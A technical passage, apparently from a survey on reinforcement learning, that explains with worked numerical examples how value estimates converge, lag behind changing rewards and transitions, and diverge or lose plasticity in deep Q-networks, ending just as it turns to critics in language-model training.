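The size of a change in the values doesn't determine whether the optimal policy changes. In state A, staying forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) and going is worth 2γ/(1 − γ), so going is better whenever γ is above ½. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies V(B) by ten but doesn't change the policy. Lowering γ from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the best action in A from going to staying, though V(B) falls only from 4.08 to 3.92.

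### Reward changes that leave the best policy intact

Some large reward changes have no effect on the best policy. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add the following to the reward for every step from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. They sum to −Φ(s₀) because all the other terms cancel. The return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount under every policy, and all the Q-values in state s fall by Φ(s), which preserves their order. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed this method in 1999 and proved that no other addition that depends only on the state, the action and the next state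 preserves the best policy in every possible problem.

In the two-state problem, let Φ be 0 for A and −10 for B. The reward for staying in A is still 1, but the reward for going to B becomes −9 and the reward in B becomes 3. The new values are 18 for A and 30 for B, and going is still better than staying by 0.8. The best policy is the same even though the reward for going changed by 9, while lowering B's reward alone by 1 would change it.

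Designers use shaping to speed up learning. If Φ equals the optimal values, the new optimal values are all zero. The best action in each state then has an expected reward of zero and every other action has a negative one, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead.

Adding a constant to every reward is a form of shaping if the process never ends. If the process can end, the terminal state must have a potential of zero, and adding a constant may change the optimal policy. In "quit or wait" at γ = 0.9, quitting is worth 1 and waiting forever is worth 0. Adding 0.2 to the reward at every step makes quitting worth 1.2 and waiting forever worth 2, so waiting becomes optimal.

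Shaping preserves the best policy, but it can temporarily mislead an agent that is still using its old values. With the potentials above, an agent that starts from the old values of 18 and 20 and applies the new rewards estimates the value of going as −9 + 0.9 × 20 = 9 and the value of staying as 17.2. Under exact value iteration, "stay" looks better until the seventh round raises the estimate for B far enough. Subtracting Φ from the stored values when the rewards change would avoid the mistake.

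### A change that stops

If the problem changes once and then stays constant, the original convergence proof still applies, with the old values as the starting guess. When B's reward falls to 1, the old values are wrong by at most 10, so after n rounds the error is at most 10 × 0.9ⁿ. The policy is optimal again after just one round, when the estimates are 18 for A and 19 for B, because staying in A is then worth 17.2 and going to B is worth 17.1.

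Old values are a good starting guess only if the change was small. In this case, the old values and zeros are both wrong by 10. If B's reward had fallen only to 1.9, the old values would be wrong by at most 1 and zeros by 19. Reducing the error to 0.01 would then take 44 rounds from the old values and 72 from zeros.

Csáji and Monostori saw this advantage in simulations of a workshop with 20 machines and a few dozen jobs, where an agent based on Q-learning tried to finish all the work as early as possible. Partway through, a machine broke down or was added, or a job arrived or was cancelled. Continuing from the old values was much more efficient than starting again, and they concluded that typical changes in the solution are much smaller than the worst-case bounds.

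Q-learning also converges again after a single change, but with step sizes of 1/t it does so even more slowly than when learning from scratch. If B's reward changes after 1,000 updates, halving the error takes about a million more. With a constant step size of 0.1, it takes 69 updates, but the estimates stay noisy. An agent that has stopped exploring and always stays in A won't find out that B's reward has gone back up.

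### Variation within fixed limits

Traffic, weather or the condition of a machine may keep changing but stay close to a typical state. In *ε-MDPs*, Szita, Takács and Lörincz (2002) model this as a base problem whose transition probabilities can change at every step, as long as their summed absolute difference from the base stays within ε for each state and action. They point out that value iteration then applies a different operator in each round and need not have a fixed point. At best, the value estimates can be expected to end up near the solution of the base problem.

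For Q-learning, Szita and colleagues prove that the largest error eventually stays, with probability 1, within

2γMε / (1 − γ)

where M is the difference between the largest and smallest optimal Q-values in the base problem. The proof pairs each actual next state with one from the base problem so that the two agree with probability at least 1 − ε. When they agree, the change has no effect on the learning target. When they disagree, the target is wrong by at most γM, so on average it is wrong by at most γMε. The contraction argument then limits how much these errors can accumulate.

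In the two-state problem, the Q-values are 17.2, 18 and 20, so M is 2.8. If B sends the agent back to A with a probability that varies between 0 and 1%, ε is 0.02 and the error eventually stays within about 1. Even if the probability stayed at 1%, V(B) would fall only to 19.8.

Csáji and Monostori extend the model to (ε, δ)-MDPs, in which rewards may also vary, by up to δ. The limits need to hold only in the long run, so a finite number of larger disturbances does no harm. Their theorem covers value iteration, Q-learning and temporal-difference learning, and gives a final radius of

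4/(1 − γ) × [ εγ‖r‖/(1 − γ)² + δ/(1 − γ) ]

The bracket is the largest distance between the base solution and the solution of any momentary problem. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and fixed transitions, the bracket is 1 and the radius is 40, twice the largest value in the two-state problem. For exact value iteration, a direct argument gives a radius of 1. Each round multiplies the existing error by at most 0.9 and adds at most 0.1, so the long-run error is at most 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

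The theorem is looser because it covers any sequence of contractions whose fixed points are near the base solution, and applying such a sequence can produce values far from those fixed points. Csáji and Monostori construct two maps on the number line with fixed points 1 and −1. Each map shrinks the distance between any two points by a factor of 0.9, but moves points on one side of its fixed point to the other. Alternating between the maps from a start at 0 gives 1.9, −3.61, 5.15, −6.53 and so on, and the values end up swinging between 19 and −19.

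Value iteration can also produce estimates outside the range of the momentary solutions. Suppose states A and B always lead to each other, and the only reward is a 1 that is paid in A in even rounds and in B in odd rounds. With γ = 0.9, the solution of each momentary problem is 5.26 for the state with the reward and 4.74 for the other. But value iteration that uses the current rewards in each round approaches an alternation between (10, 0) and (0, 10) for (A, B). If the agent takes one step per round, these estimates are the reverse of the true values. After an even round they are near 10 for A and 0 for B, but in the next round B has the reward, and an agent that starts there collects a reward at every step.

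When rewards and transitions keep varying within fixed limits, there is a unique set of solutions rather than a single one. Li, Adjé and colleagues (2022), in *Set-based Value Operators for Non-stationary and Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, start with a set of value functions and apply every possible Bellman operator to every member in each round. This map is a contraction with factor γ in the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any member of either set lies from the nearest member of the other. By Banach's theorem, the map leaves exactly one closed and bounded set unchanged. Ordinary value iteration gets arbitrarily close to this set however the rewards and transitions vary within those limits, and estimates that enter the set stay in it.

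In the alternating example, the set is the line segment from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Li and colleagues also show how to bound the set without computing it. Because Bellman operators are monotone, one can run the iteration once with the most favourable rewards and transitions in each state and once with the least favourable. In the example, this gives an upper bound of 10 and a lower bound of 0 for each state. The two states can't both be at 10, or both at 0, because their values add up to 10 everywhere on the segment. If the conditions in each state vary independently of those in other states, the set contains its own highest and lowest value functions.

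Csáji and Monostori tested SARSA in grid worlds of 100 squares with 10 mines. A step cost 5, a mine cost 100, and reaching the goal earned 100. At every step, the environment could move the agent to a random neighbouring square. The probability of this changed from step to step, and the costs also changed at random. The table shows the average total cost, with gains as negative numbers, over 1,000 random worlds with 10,000 episodes each.

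| Highest probability of a random move | Largest change in costs | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −55.5 |
| 0 | 50 | −42.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −16.7 |
| 0 | 100 | −6.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 68.7 |

Changing transitions reportedly hurt performance much more than changing costs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because random moves make the goal harder to reach even for an agent with perfect value estimates.

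### Drift without limit

If the solution keeps moving in one direction, the agent can't converge to anything, but it can follow at a distance. Let Vₜ* be the solution of the problem at time t, and suppose that it moves by at most d per update. An exact update multiplies the agent's error by at most γ, and the movement of the target adds at most d:

‖Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ₊₁*‖ ≤ γ‖Vₜ − Vₜ*‖ + d

Over repeated updates, the influence of the initial error disappears and the movements contribute d + γd + γ²d + …, so the remaining error is at most d/(1 − γ). *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same inequality with a bound on the solution's movement in place of d. If rewards drift by η per update, the solution moves by at most η/(1 − γ) per update, so the remaining error is at most η/(1 − γ)².

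If B's reward rises by 0.01 per update and γ is 0.9, V(B) rises by 0.1 per update and the estimate ends up exactly 1 too low, or ten updates behind. At γ = 0.99, the same change in reward leaves the estimate 100 too low, because V(B) rises ten times as fast and the estimate is a hundred updates behind. Running ten rounds of value iteration between changes, instead of one, would reduce the error at γ = 0.9 from 1 to about 0.15.

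The lag often has little effect on the agent's choices, because it affects the estimated values of several actions at once. Suppose B's reward starts at 2 and falls by 0.01 per update. The agent overestimates V(B) by about 1, but it also overestimates the value of staying in A for one more step and leaving later, so it switches from "go" to "stay" only one update late.

Even an agent that tracked the moving solution perfectly would mispredict its rewards, because Vₜ* is the correct value for a problem that stays as it is at time t. If B's reward is r now and rises by 0.01 at every step the agent takes, Vₜ* gives a value of 10r, but the agent's discounted rewards will total 10r + 0.9. Correct values would have to account for the drift, as in Chen and Allen's equations with a separate value function for each time step, but the agent would need to know how the problem will change.

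Hadiji, Sachs and Guzmán (2024), in *Tracking Solutions of Time-Varying Variational Inequalities*, bound the sum of squared errors over a whole run. For an exact update with contraction factor γ, the sum is at most

W/(1 − γ)² + e₁²/(1 − γ)

where e₁ is the initial error and W is the sum of the squared movements of the target. Squaring makes many small movements count for less than one large one. A total movement of 10 contributes 100 to W if it happens in a single jump, but only 1 if it happens in 100 equal steps. Hadiji and colleagues show that the factor 1/(1 − γ)² can't be improved in general. Steady drift comes close to the bound, since the error is then d/(1 − γ) at nearly every update.

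Some sequences of problems are impossible to track, because a method has to give each estimate before it sees the next problem. For example, if a coin toss sets B's reward to 0 or 2 in every round, the momentary solution jumps between 0 and 20, and no estimate given in advance is reliably close. Tracking is the wrong aim in such a case, though. An agent in B can expect an average reward of 1 per step, so 10 is the correct estimate before every toss.

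### Drift and noise together

When an agent learns from samples, the small steps that average out noise also increase the lag. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, extends the result of Hadiji and colleagues to noisy updates with a constant step size α. For temporal-difference learning of a fixed policy's values, the expected sum of squared errors over N updates is at most

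e₁² / (α(1 − γ)) + ατσ²N / ((1 − γ)(2 − α(1 − γ))) + W / (α²(1 − γ)²)

The first term comes from the initial error, the second from noise and the third from the movement of the target. The noise in a single update has variance at most σ². The factor τ is 1 if the noise in each update has mean zero given everything before it, and larger if the noise tends to persist. If the correlation between the noise in successive updates is 0.9 and is multiplied by 0.9 with each further update, τ is 19.

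Suppose B's reward is randomly 2 above or below an average that drifts by 0.01 per update. With γ = 0.9, the target moves by 0.1 per update and σ² is 4. Once the initial error has disappeared, the errors are as follows.

| Step size α | Lag | Typical error from noise | Combined error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.4 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.4 | 10.1 |
| 0.37 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
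| 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 4.7 |

Khodadadian ignores the initial error and minimises a slightly simplified form of the bound, which gives

α = ( 2W / ((1 − γ)τσ²N) )^(1/3)

provided that the result is at most 1. In the example it is about 0.37. In a model with one state and normally distributed noise, no method can improve on the worst-case error of this step size by more than a constant factor, within a certain range of drift speeds. This is true even of a method that sees all later observations before it gives any estimate. The constant factor could be large, however, since the upper bound has a constant of 2 and the lower bound 1/4,096.

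The best step size depends on the drift and the noise, which an agent usually doesn't know. Khodadadian therefore runs several learners in parallel, with step sizes of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and gives more weight to those that have been more accurate. For 1,000 updates, 11 learners are enough. Judging their accuracy requires unbiased observations of the current values, which a simulator can supply. It follows the policy from a given state, stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, and divides the last reward by 1 − γ. On average this equals the discounted total, because a reward k steps away is selected with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ. Each observation takes 1/(1 − γ) simulated steps on average. Khodadadian doesn't show that combining the learners needs fewer samples than smoothing these observations directly.

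The bound holds only for a fixed policy, and the agent must be able to sample a transition from every state in every round, which in practice requires a simulator. The transition probabilities may change only in ways that keep the long-run share of time in each state the same, so that all the operators are contractions in one norm. Khodadadian leaves open the case of an agent that learns from a single run through a changing world.

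### Values frozen at deployment

Developers may stop an agent's learning when they deploy it. If the frozen policy was optimal and no reward then changes by more than Δ, the agent loses at most 2Δ/(1 − γ) compared with the new best policy. This is because the best achievable value and the frozen policy's value each change by at most Δ/(1 − γ), since the bounds of Csáji and Monostori also hold for fixed policies. When B's reward falls to 1, the bound is 20, but the actual loss is 1. The loss can also come close to the bound. If an agent chooses once between two loops that give rewards of 1.01 and 1 per step, and the rewards then change to 0.01 and 2, the frozen policy has a value of 0.1 instead of 20.

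An agent may also keep frozen values for the states but look one step ahead with current rewards. This helps if the reward for staying in A rises from 1 to 3. The agent then rates staying at 3 + 0.9 × 18 = 19.2 and going at 18, so it correctly stays and earns 30, while a frozen policy would go to B and earn 18. But it does harm after the shaping change described earlier, when a frozen policy loses nothing but this agent stays in A forever and earns 10 instead of 18.

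Frozen values also become poor forecasts. After B's reward falls to 1, the stored value of B is still 20, but the agent will collect only 10. Each step in B produces a Bellman error of 1, so the discrepancy is easy to detect if someone is monitoring the error.

Freezing the value estimates is better if they are accurate and the problem doesn't change. In the example with noisy rewards, a learner with α = 0.1 would keep fluctuating by about 1.4 around the correct value of B, while a frozen estimate would stay correct. Under continuing drift, the frozen estimate's error grows without limit. At a drift of 0.1 per update, it exceeds the error of the best learner in the table after about 39 updates, provided the learner can still learn, which isn't guaranteed for a neural network.

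## Do deep networks reach the solution, and can they follow it when it moves?

Deep Q-learning rarely produces unbounded values in practice, but its values can settle far from the correct ones. Long training on changing targets can also leave a network unable to learn new targets. The linear theory only partly covers deep networks, because a deep network computes its own features from raw inputs such as screen images, and these features change during training.

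The standard example is DQN, the deep Q-network that DeepMind introduced in 2013 to play Atari games. It trains on random samples from a replay buffer of past transitions, so most of its data come from older policies. Its targets also contain its own estimates, and it approximates values with a neural network, so it has all three parts of the deadly triad.

### How often the values diverge

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) tested 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with three runs of each. The rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so every true value had to lie between −100 and 100. The paper calls any estimate outside that range a soft divergence. Soft divergence was common, but the estimates did not overflow the computer's number format in any of the roughly 57,000 runs. Many rose above a million and then fell back below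 100.

Plain Q-learning diverged softly in 61% of runs, partly because taking the maximum of noisy estimates biases the result upward. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the next action with one network and valuing it with another, and it diverged softly in about 10% of runs. Using ten observed rewards per target instead of one cut plain Q-learning's rate from 94% to 21%. Sampling transitions with large errors more often, which moves the data further from the agent's own behaviour, raised the rate of soft divergence from 52% to 77%.

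Runs with unrealistic values usually scored low, but some with estimates around 1,000 still played reasonably well, probably because the actions were still ranked in roughly the right order. Larger networks scored best but, under plain Q-learning, also had the most soft divergence.

The largest of these networks had only 512 units in its main hidden layer. In more recent work, much larger networks often perform worse, even if their values stay finite. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the scores of DQN and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, fall consistently as their networks become deeper and wider. In *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large value networks collapsed if they lacked residual connections, which let signals skip layers, and most other designs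 also degraded severely.

The cause may depend on the architecture. *TQL* (2026) examines transformers, the networks behind language models, which use attention to weight the parts of their input. When transformers are trained to estimate values, their attention collapses as they grow larger. Preventing the collapse allowed larger transformers to learn better value estimates.

### Target networks

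DQN's main protection against divergence is a target network, a copy of the value network whose parameters θ̄ stay fixed for k training steps. The agent trains the main network, with parameters θ, towards

r + γ max_a′ Q_θ̄(s′,a′)

and then copies θ into θ̄. While the copy stays fixed, the targets don't depend on θ, so training is ordinary least-squares regression, as *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) points out. The replacements of the copy form an outer loop of successive approximation, in which each round applies the Bellman operator and then fits the result. With k = 1 the method is ordinary temporal-difference learning, and with very large k it completes the fit in every round.

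Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, show that this helps if complete fits would converge but single steps don't. Adding a second parameter, b, to the θ, 2θ example illustrates this. The estimates become θ for state 1 and 2θ + b for state 2. Both states lead to state 2, and the data again come equally from both. The formula can now represent any two values, so a complete fit reproduces the Bellman step and shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. Single steps still diverge at γ = 0.9. With a step size of 0.1, average updates converge if the agent waits at least ten steps between refreshes of the copy, and diverge otherwise.

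With a step size of 0.01, the agent has to wait at least 89 steps. If k stays fixed while the step size shrinks towards zero, the agent eventually makes too little progress per round for the target network to help. Fellows and colleagues prove the general result that a target network doesn't improve convergence in the limit when step sizes decay. It can improve convergence when the step size is constant, but noise keeps the parameters fluctuating within a region around the solution. In their test on Baird's star problem, with γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.01, the estimates diverged for k = 1, 5 and 10 and converged for k of 500 or more.

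A target network doesn't help if the complete fit itself diverges. In the original θ, 2θ example, each complete round multiplies θ by 1.08. After k steps towards a fixed copy, the factor is

1.08 − 0.08(1 − 2.5α)ᵏ

which is above 1 for every k and every small step size α. Fellows and colleagues propose a penalty on the difference between the two networks, which leaves the solution unchanged, and claim that it can always make complete fits converge. It can't do so here. A penalty of strength c changes the factor for a complete round to (2.7 + c)/(2.5 + c), which is closer to 1 but still above it. Their more general penalty can bring the factor below 1 only by making the inner regression diverge.

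Waiting longer between refreshes of the copy can even cause divergence. Suppose the estimate for state 2 is −2θ and all the data come from state 1. A complete round multiplies θ by −1.8, so θ changes sign and grows. With a step size of 0.1, the agent converges if it refreshes the copy every 11 steps or fewer, and diverges at 12 or more. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) proves that for linear formulas, convergence with single steps doesn't imply convergence with complete fits, or vice versa. It describes single steps, partial fits and complete fits as three ways of solving the same linear equations. If single steps converge for small step sizes, then partial fits with any finite number of steps between refreshes also converge for some step size.

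A target network therefore changes the path the estimates take but usually not where they end up. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes this point about the projected Bellman equation, whose solution can be far from the true values.

*Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (Che, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) combines a target network with a linear formula that has more parameters than there are distinct state-action pairs in the data. The formula can then fit every target exactly, so the weighting of the data no longer affects the solution. If the data cover all state-action pairs, the estimates converge with a suitable step size and a large enough k. If they don't, convergence also requires that the values the formula extrapolates to unseen pairs not exceed the largest fitted value in magnitude. Complete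 episodes meet this condition because every state that supplies a target also appears in the training data.

Che and colleagues compared convergence rates on Baird's star problem with γ = 0.95. Ordinary temporal-difference learning diverged. With a target network, the error fell by about 0.38% per iteration, compared with 0.0019% when they minimised the Bellman error and 0.00045% with GTD2, one of the gradient methods.

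These theorems concern linear formulas or assume that the inner regression behaves well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls DQN convergent, citing a 2023 proof for a version that trains a deep network in small random batches. The claim holds only under the proof's conditions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* warns that such conditions are demanding for neural networks and off-policy data.

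### Normalisation instead of a target network

Another approach is to limit how strongly an update for one state changes the estimates for others. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) gives a condition under which a small update to a deep network is a contraction in the maximum norm. For each state-action pair, the pair's own correction must affect its estimate more than (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times as strongly as all other corrections combined. This factor is 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99. A table meets the condition because its entries don't affect one another. A network that generalises widely is unlikely to meet it but may still converge.

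Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations, separately for each input, to have mean zero and a fixed spread. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proves that layer normalisation combined with a penalty on large weights can make temporal-difference learning converge without a target network, even on off-policy data.

The core of the argument is easiest to see when only the last layer learns. Suppose a change of length 1 in the weights changes the estimate by x at the current state and by y at the next state. Its average effect on the update, measured along the same direction, is the average of γxy − x², and the change grows if this average is positive. Completing the square shows that γxy − x² is at most γ²y²/4. If normalisation keeps the feature vectors at length 1 or less, y is at most 1, so a penalty stronger than γ²/4 makes every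 such change shrink, whatever the data. In a full network the features also change, and the proof must control a second term that comes from the network's curvature.

The penalty can move the solution a long way. Suppose one parameter with a feature of 1 represents the value of B in the two-state problem, which is 20 at γ = 0.9. A penalty of strength c changes the solution to

2/(1 − γ + c)

When c = γ²/4 ≈ 0.2, this is only 6.6. The guarantee covers the worst case, so a weaker penalty may be enough in practice.

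Gallici and colleagues also built a practical algorithm, PQN, which has no target network and replaces the replay buffer with many copies of the environment running in parallel. It was competitive with Rainbow on Atari and up to 50 times faster than DQN. But *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* finds that PQN's performance also falls as its network grows.

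### Are the values right?

Developers can easily measure how well a network satisfies Bellman's equation on its training data, but a good fit doesn't show that the values are correct. Suppose an agent in the two-state problem has recorded the move from A to B, with its reward of 0, but has no transition that starts in B. The policy is to go to B, and its data impose a single equation:

V(A) = 0.9·V(B)

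The true values of 18 and 20 satisfy this equation, but so do 90 and 100. With those estimates, the Bellman error on the dataset is zero, while the value errors are 72 and 80. If the estimate is correct at A but 0 at B, the Bellman error at A is 18 even though the value error there is zero. One recorded step in B would add the equation V(B) = 2 + 0.9·V(B) and leave only the true solution.

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves that Bellman's equation has infinitely many solutions on a dataset whenever the data omit a state-action pair that the policy would reach from the recorded ones.

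Errors can also cancel when no data are missing. For a fixed policy, the Bellman error in a state equals the value error in that state minus γ times the expected value error at the next step. If γ is 0.99 and every estimate is too high by 100, the Bellman error is only 1. If each estimate is instead wrong by 1 in a random direction, the average absolute Bellman error is also about 1, although the value errors are a hundred times smaller.

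Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on simulated robots by training networks to evaluate an expert policy, using data from the expert or from noisy versions of it. They compared minimising the Bellman error directly with fitted Q-evaluation, which used a target network. The table shows their results for a humanoid robot, with the Bellman error as a mean square and the value error as a fraction of the average true value.

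| Noise in the data | Direct method: Bellman error | Direct method: value error | Fitted method: Bellman error | Fitted method: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 633.68 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

At the highest noise level, the fitted method's Bellman error was nearly 7,000 times as large as the direct method's, but its value error was less than a sixth as large. The direct method can reduce the Bellman error by adjusting the estimate at the next state, even if no data support the adjustment. The fitted method keeps that estimate fixed during each regression and relies on the network to generalise to missing transitions. The network doesn't always generalise well. On a one-legged robot, the fitted method's value error reached 0.40 at a noise level of 0.4.

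The Bellman error can still be informative. Fujimoto and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with the value error among networks trained by the same method, on the policy's own data. It was misleading when used to compare different methods, and when used as a training objective on off-policy data.

A more direct check is to run the policy, add up the discounted rewards and compare the total with the estimate. In the example with missing data, one run from A would return 18 instead of the predicted 90. The total contains no value estimates, so errors can't cancel as they do in the Bellman error. A run has to cover nearly five effective horizons to capture 99% of the value of a constant reward.

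The check takes more runs when rewards are random. If B gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability, the discounted total has a standard deviation of about 4.6 around its mean of 20. A developer would need about 85 independent runs to estimate the value with a standard error of 0.5. Running the policy may also be dangerous or impossible, which is often the reason for learning from stored data.

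Comparing value estimates with observed returns can't show whether another action would be better. The worse solution in Mehta and Meyn's two-state example would pass this check. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can converge to a suboptimal policy without any diagnostic sign. The limit of 100 in the Atari experiments is useful for flagging estimates that are too high, but it is a weak test because an estimate of 50 can also be badly wrong.

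### Loss of plasticity

Networks trained on a long series of tasks can gradually lose their ability to learn new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before. A network can lose plasticity even in a fixed environment, because its targets depend on its own estimates and change as those estimates change. Even exact value iteration produces new targets in every round until it converges. A network has to fit each new set of targets starting from the weights it learned on the previous set. The agent also visits new states as its policy improves.

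One cause is dead units. Many networks use units that compute max(0, wx + b), where x is the input and w and b are adjustable. Suppose x always lies between 0 and 1, and a large update leaves w = 2 and b = −5. The output and its gradient with respect to w and b are then zero for every input, so further training on the same range of inputs can't revive the unit.

Growing weights are another cause. With normalisation, doubling all the weights that feed into a layer leaves the network's output unchanged but halves the gradient. A step of plain gradient descent is then half as long while the weights are twice as large, so it changes the network's behaviour only a quarter as much. Clare Lyle and colleagues analysed this effect in 2024 as a fall in the effective step size. This fall makes the estimates lag further behind a moving solution.

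Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues ran the best-known experiments, published in Nature in 2024 as *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained one network on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two classes of ImageNet images. Each task had 1,200 training images, and the network received a new output layer each time. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. The tasks came in random order, so the later ones weren't harder on average.

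The same group trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method for reinforcement learning that also trains a value network. They changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. With standard settings, the robot walked well at first but became worse at adapting to later changes. Its performance also declined in long runs with constant friction, which suggests that changes in the agent's own data and targets can be enough to cause the problem.

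Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues showed in 2022 how much early training can matter. They let an agent take 100 steps, updated its networks 100,000 times on that data, and then continued training normally. The agent did not recover. In a related experiment, a fresh network learned well from data that an overtrained agent had collected but could no longer use, so the problem was in the overtrained agent's network.

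Loss of plasticity also helps explain why large value networks perform badly. In *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dynamic sparse training reduced this loss in value networks with 139 million parameters. This method uses only some of the possible connections and periodically replaces a few of them. Layer normalisation was the one architectural feature that helped under every training method. Changing only the architecture or only the training method was not enough to make large value networks work well.

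### Resets, regularisation and normalisation

The most drastic remedy is to reset some or all of the weights to random values and retrain the network from the replay buffer. Nikishin and colleagues found that periodic resets improved several agents. A reset removes dead units and oversized weights, but it discards the learned values, so performance drops until the network relearns them. This drop is acceptable in simulation but may not be when the agent controls real machinery. If the environment has changed, the buffer also contains outdated transitions, and retraining on them restores outdated values.

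Dohare and colleagues avoid most of the drop with continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny fraction of the units at a time, selected from those that contribute little to the output. Each reset unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't change the network's predictions at first. The method maintained plasticity across thousands of image tasks, and it worked on the walking robot when combined with a small weight penalty. However, it can erase what the network learned about a situation that will return, because the units involved may contribute little now.

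Regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, acts continuously and needs no stored data. It slowed the loss of plasticity in Dohare and colleagues' experiments, but a penalty biases the solution, and the bias grows with the horizon. By the formula above, a penalty of 0.001 lowers the value of B by 1% at γ = 0.9, by 9% at γ = 0.99 and by half at γ = 0.999. Penalising distance from the initial weights instead of from zero keeps the weights near a state from which the network could learn, but it also biases the values.

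Normalisation has no such direct pull on the values. It discards some information, since activations of (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) become the same after layer normalisation. It also causes the fall in effective step size unless something limits the weights, so Lyle and colleagues rescale the weights to a fixed length during training. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hojoon Lee and colleagues applied the same idea throughout a network. Their agent improved with larger networks and achieved the best results of its time across 57 simulated control tasks.

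When the weight length is fixed, the effective step size no longer falls by itself, so the designer has to choose it, balancing noise in the estimates against delay in following a moving solution. The remedies preserve a network's ability to learn, but they don't ensure that it learns the right solution.

### Successor features

If only the rewards change, an agent can avoid much of the relearning by storing its predictions about future events separately from the rewards for them. Peter Dayan proposed this for tables in 1993, and André Barreto and colleagues extended it to function approximation in 2017, in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. The method assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of known features:

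r(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_mφ_m(s,a)

For a policy π, the successor feature ψᵢ(s,a) is the expected discounted total of φᵢ, starting with action a in state s. The Q-function is then

Q_π(s,a) = w₁ψ₁(s,a) + … + w_mψ_m(s,a)

Each ψᵢ satisfies Bellman's equation for a fixed policy with φᵢ as the reward. By the usual contraction proof, this equation has a unique solution for γ < 1, and temporal-difference learning can estimate it. When the rewards change, the agent only has to find the new weights, which it can do by regression on observed rewards.

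In the two-state problem, let the first feature be 1 for staying in A and the second be 1 for a step in B. All other entries are zero, and the weights are the rewards, 1 and 2. For the policy of going to B, the successor features at γ = 0.9 are (0, 9) for "go" and (1, 8.1) for staying once and then going. Multiplying them by the weights and summing gives the familiar Q-values of 18 and 17.2. If B's reward falls to 1, the same features immediately give 9 and 9.1, so the agent switches to staying.

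The new values are correct for the old policy but not optimal, because an agent that stays in A forever earns 10, not 9.1. Barreto and colleagues therefore store successor features for several policies and choose the action with the highest value under any of them. If the features are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored one. In the example, the policy of always staying has features (10, 0) for "stay", which give the correct value of 10.

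Only two policies are possible in A, so storing both is enough for every choice of rewards. Larger problems have far too many policies to store. If the new rewards differ by at most Δ from rewards for which the agent has stored an optimal policy, its loss is at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). A frozen policy has the same worst-case bound, but the agent can do much better if another stored policy performs well under the new rewards.

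Successor features become wrong when the transitions change. If B acquires a 1% chance per step of breaking down permanently, the expected discounted number of working steps from B falls from 10 to about 9.2, and changing the reward weights cannot correct this for every task. The rewards must also fit the chosen features. If a weighted sum of the features misses the reward by up to 0.1 at each step, the values can be wrong by up to 1 at γ = 0.9 and by up to 10 at γ = 0.99. A deep network that learns successor features still trains on targets that contain its own estimates, so it can diverge or lose plasticity like any other value network. But once it has learned them for a fixed policy, its targets stay the same when the rewards change.

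## What do value estimates converge to in language-model training?

If the language model and its grader both stayed fixed, the value estimate for each partial text could converge to a single value, the average score that the model's completions of that text would receive. This needs no discounting because every response has to end. In real training, the model keeps changing, the grader sometimes changes too, and a network has to estimate the values from noisy samples. These networks, called critics, failed badly on long reasoning tasks in early 2025, when many developers had already stopped using them. By late 2026, several groups were using them again for long tasks.

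### Text as a sequence of decisions

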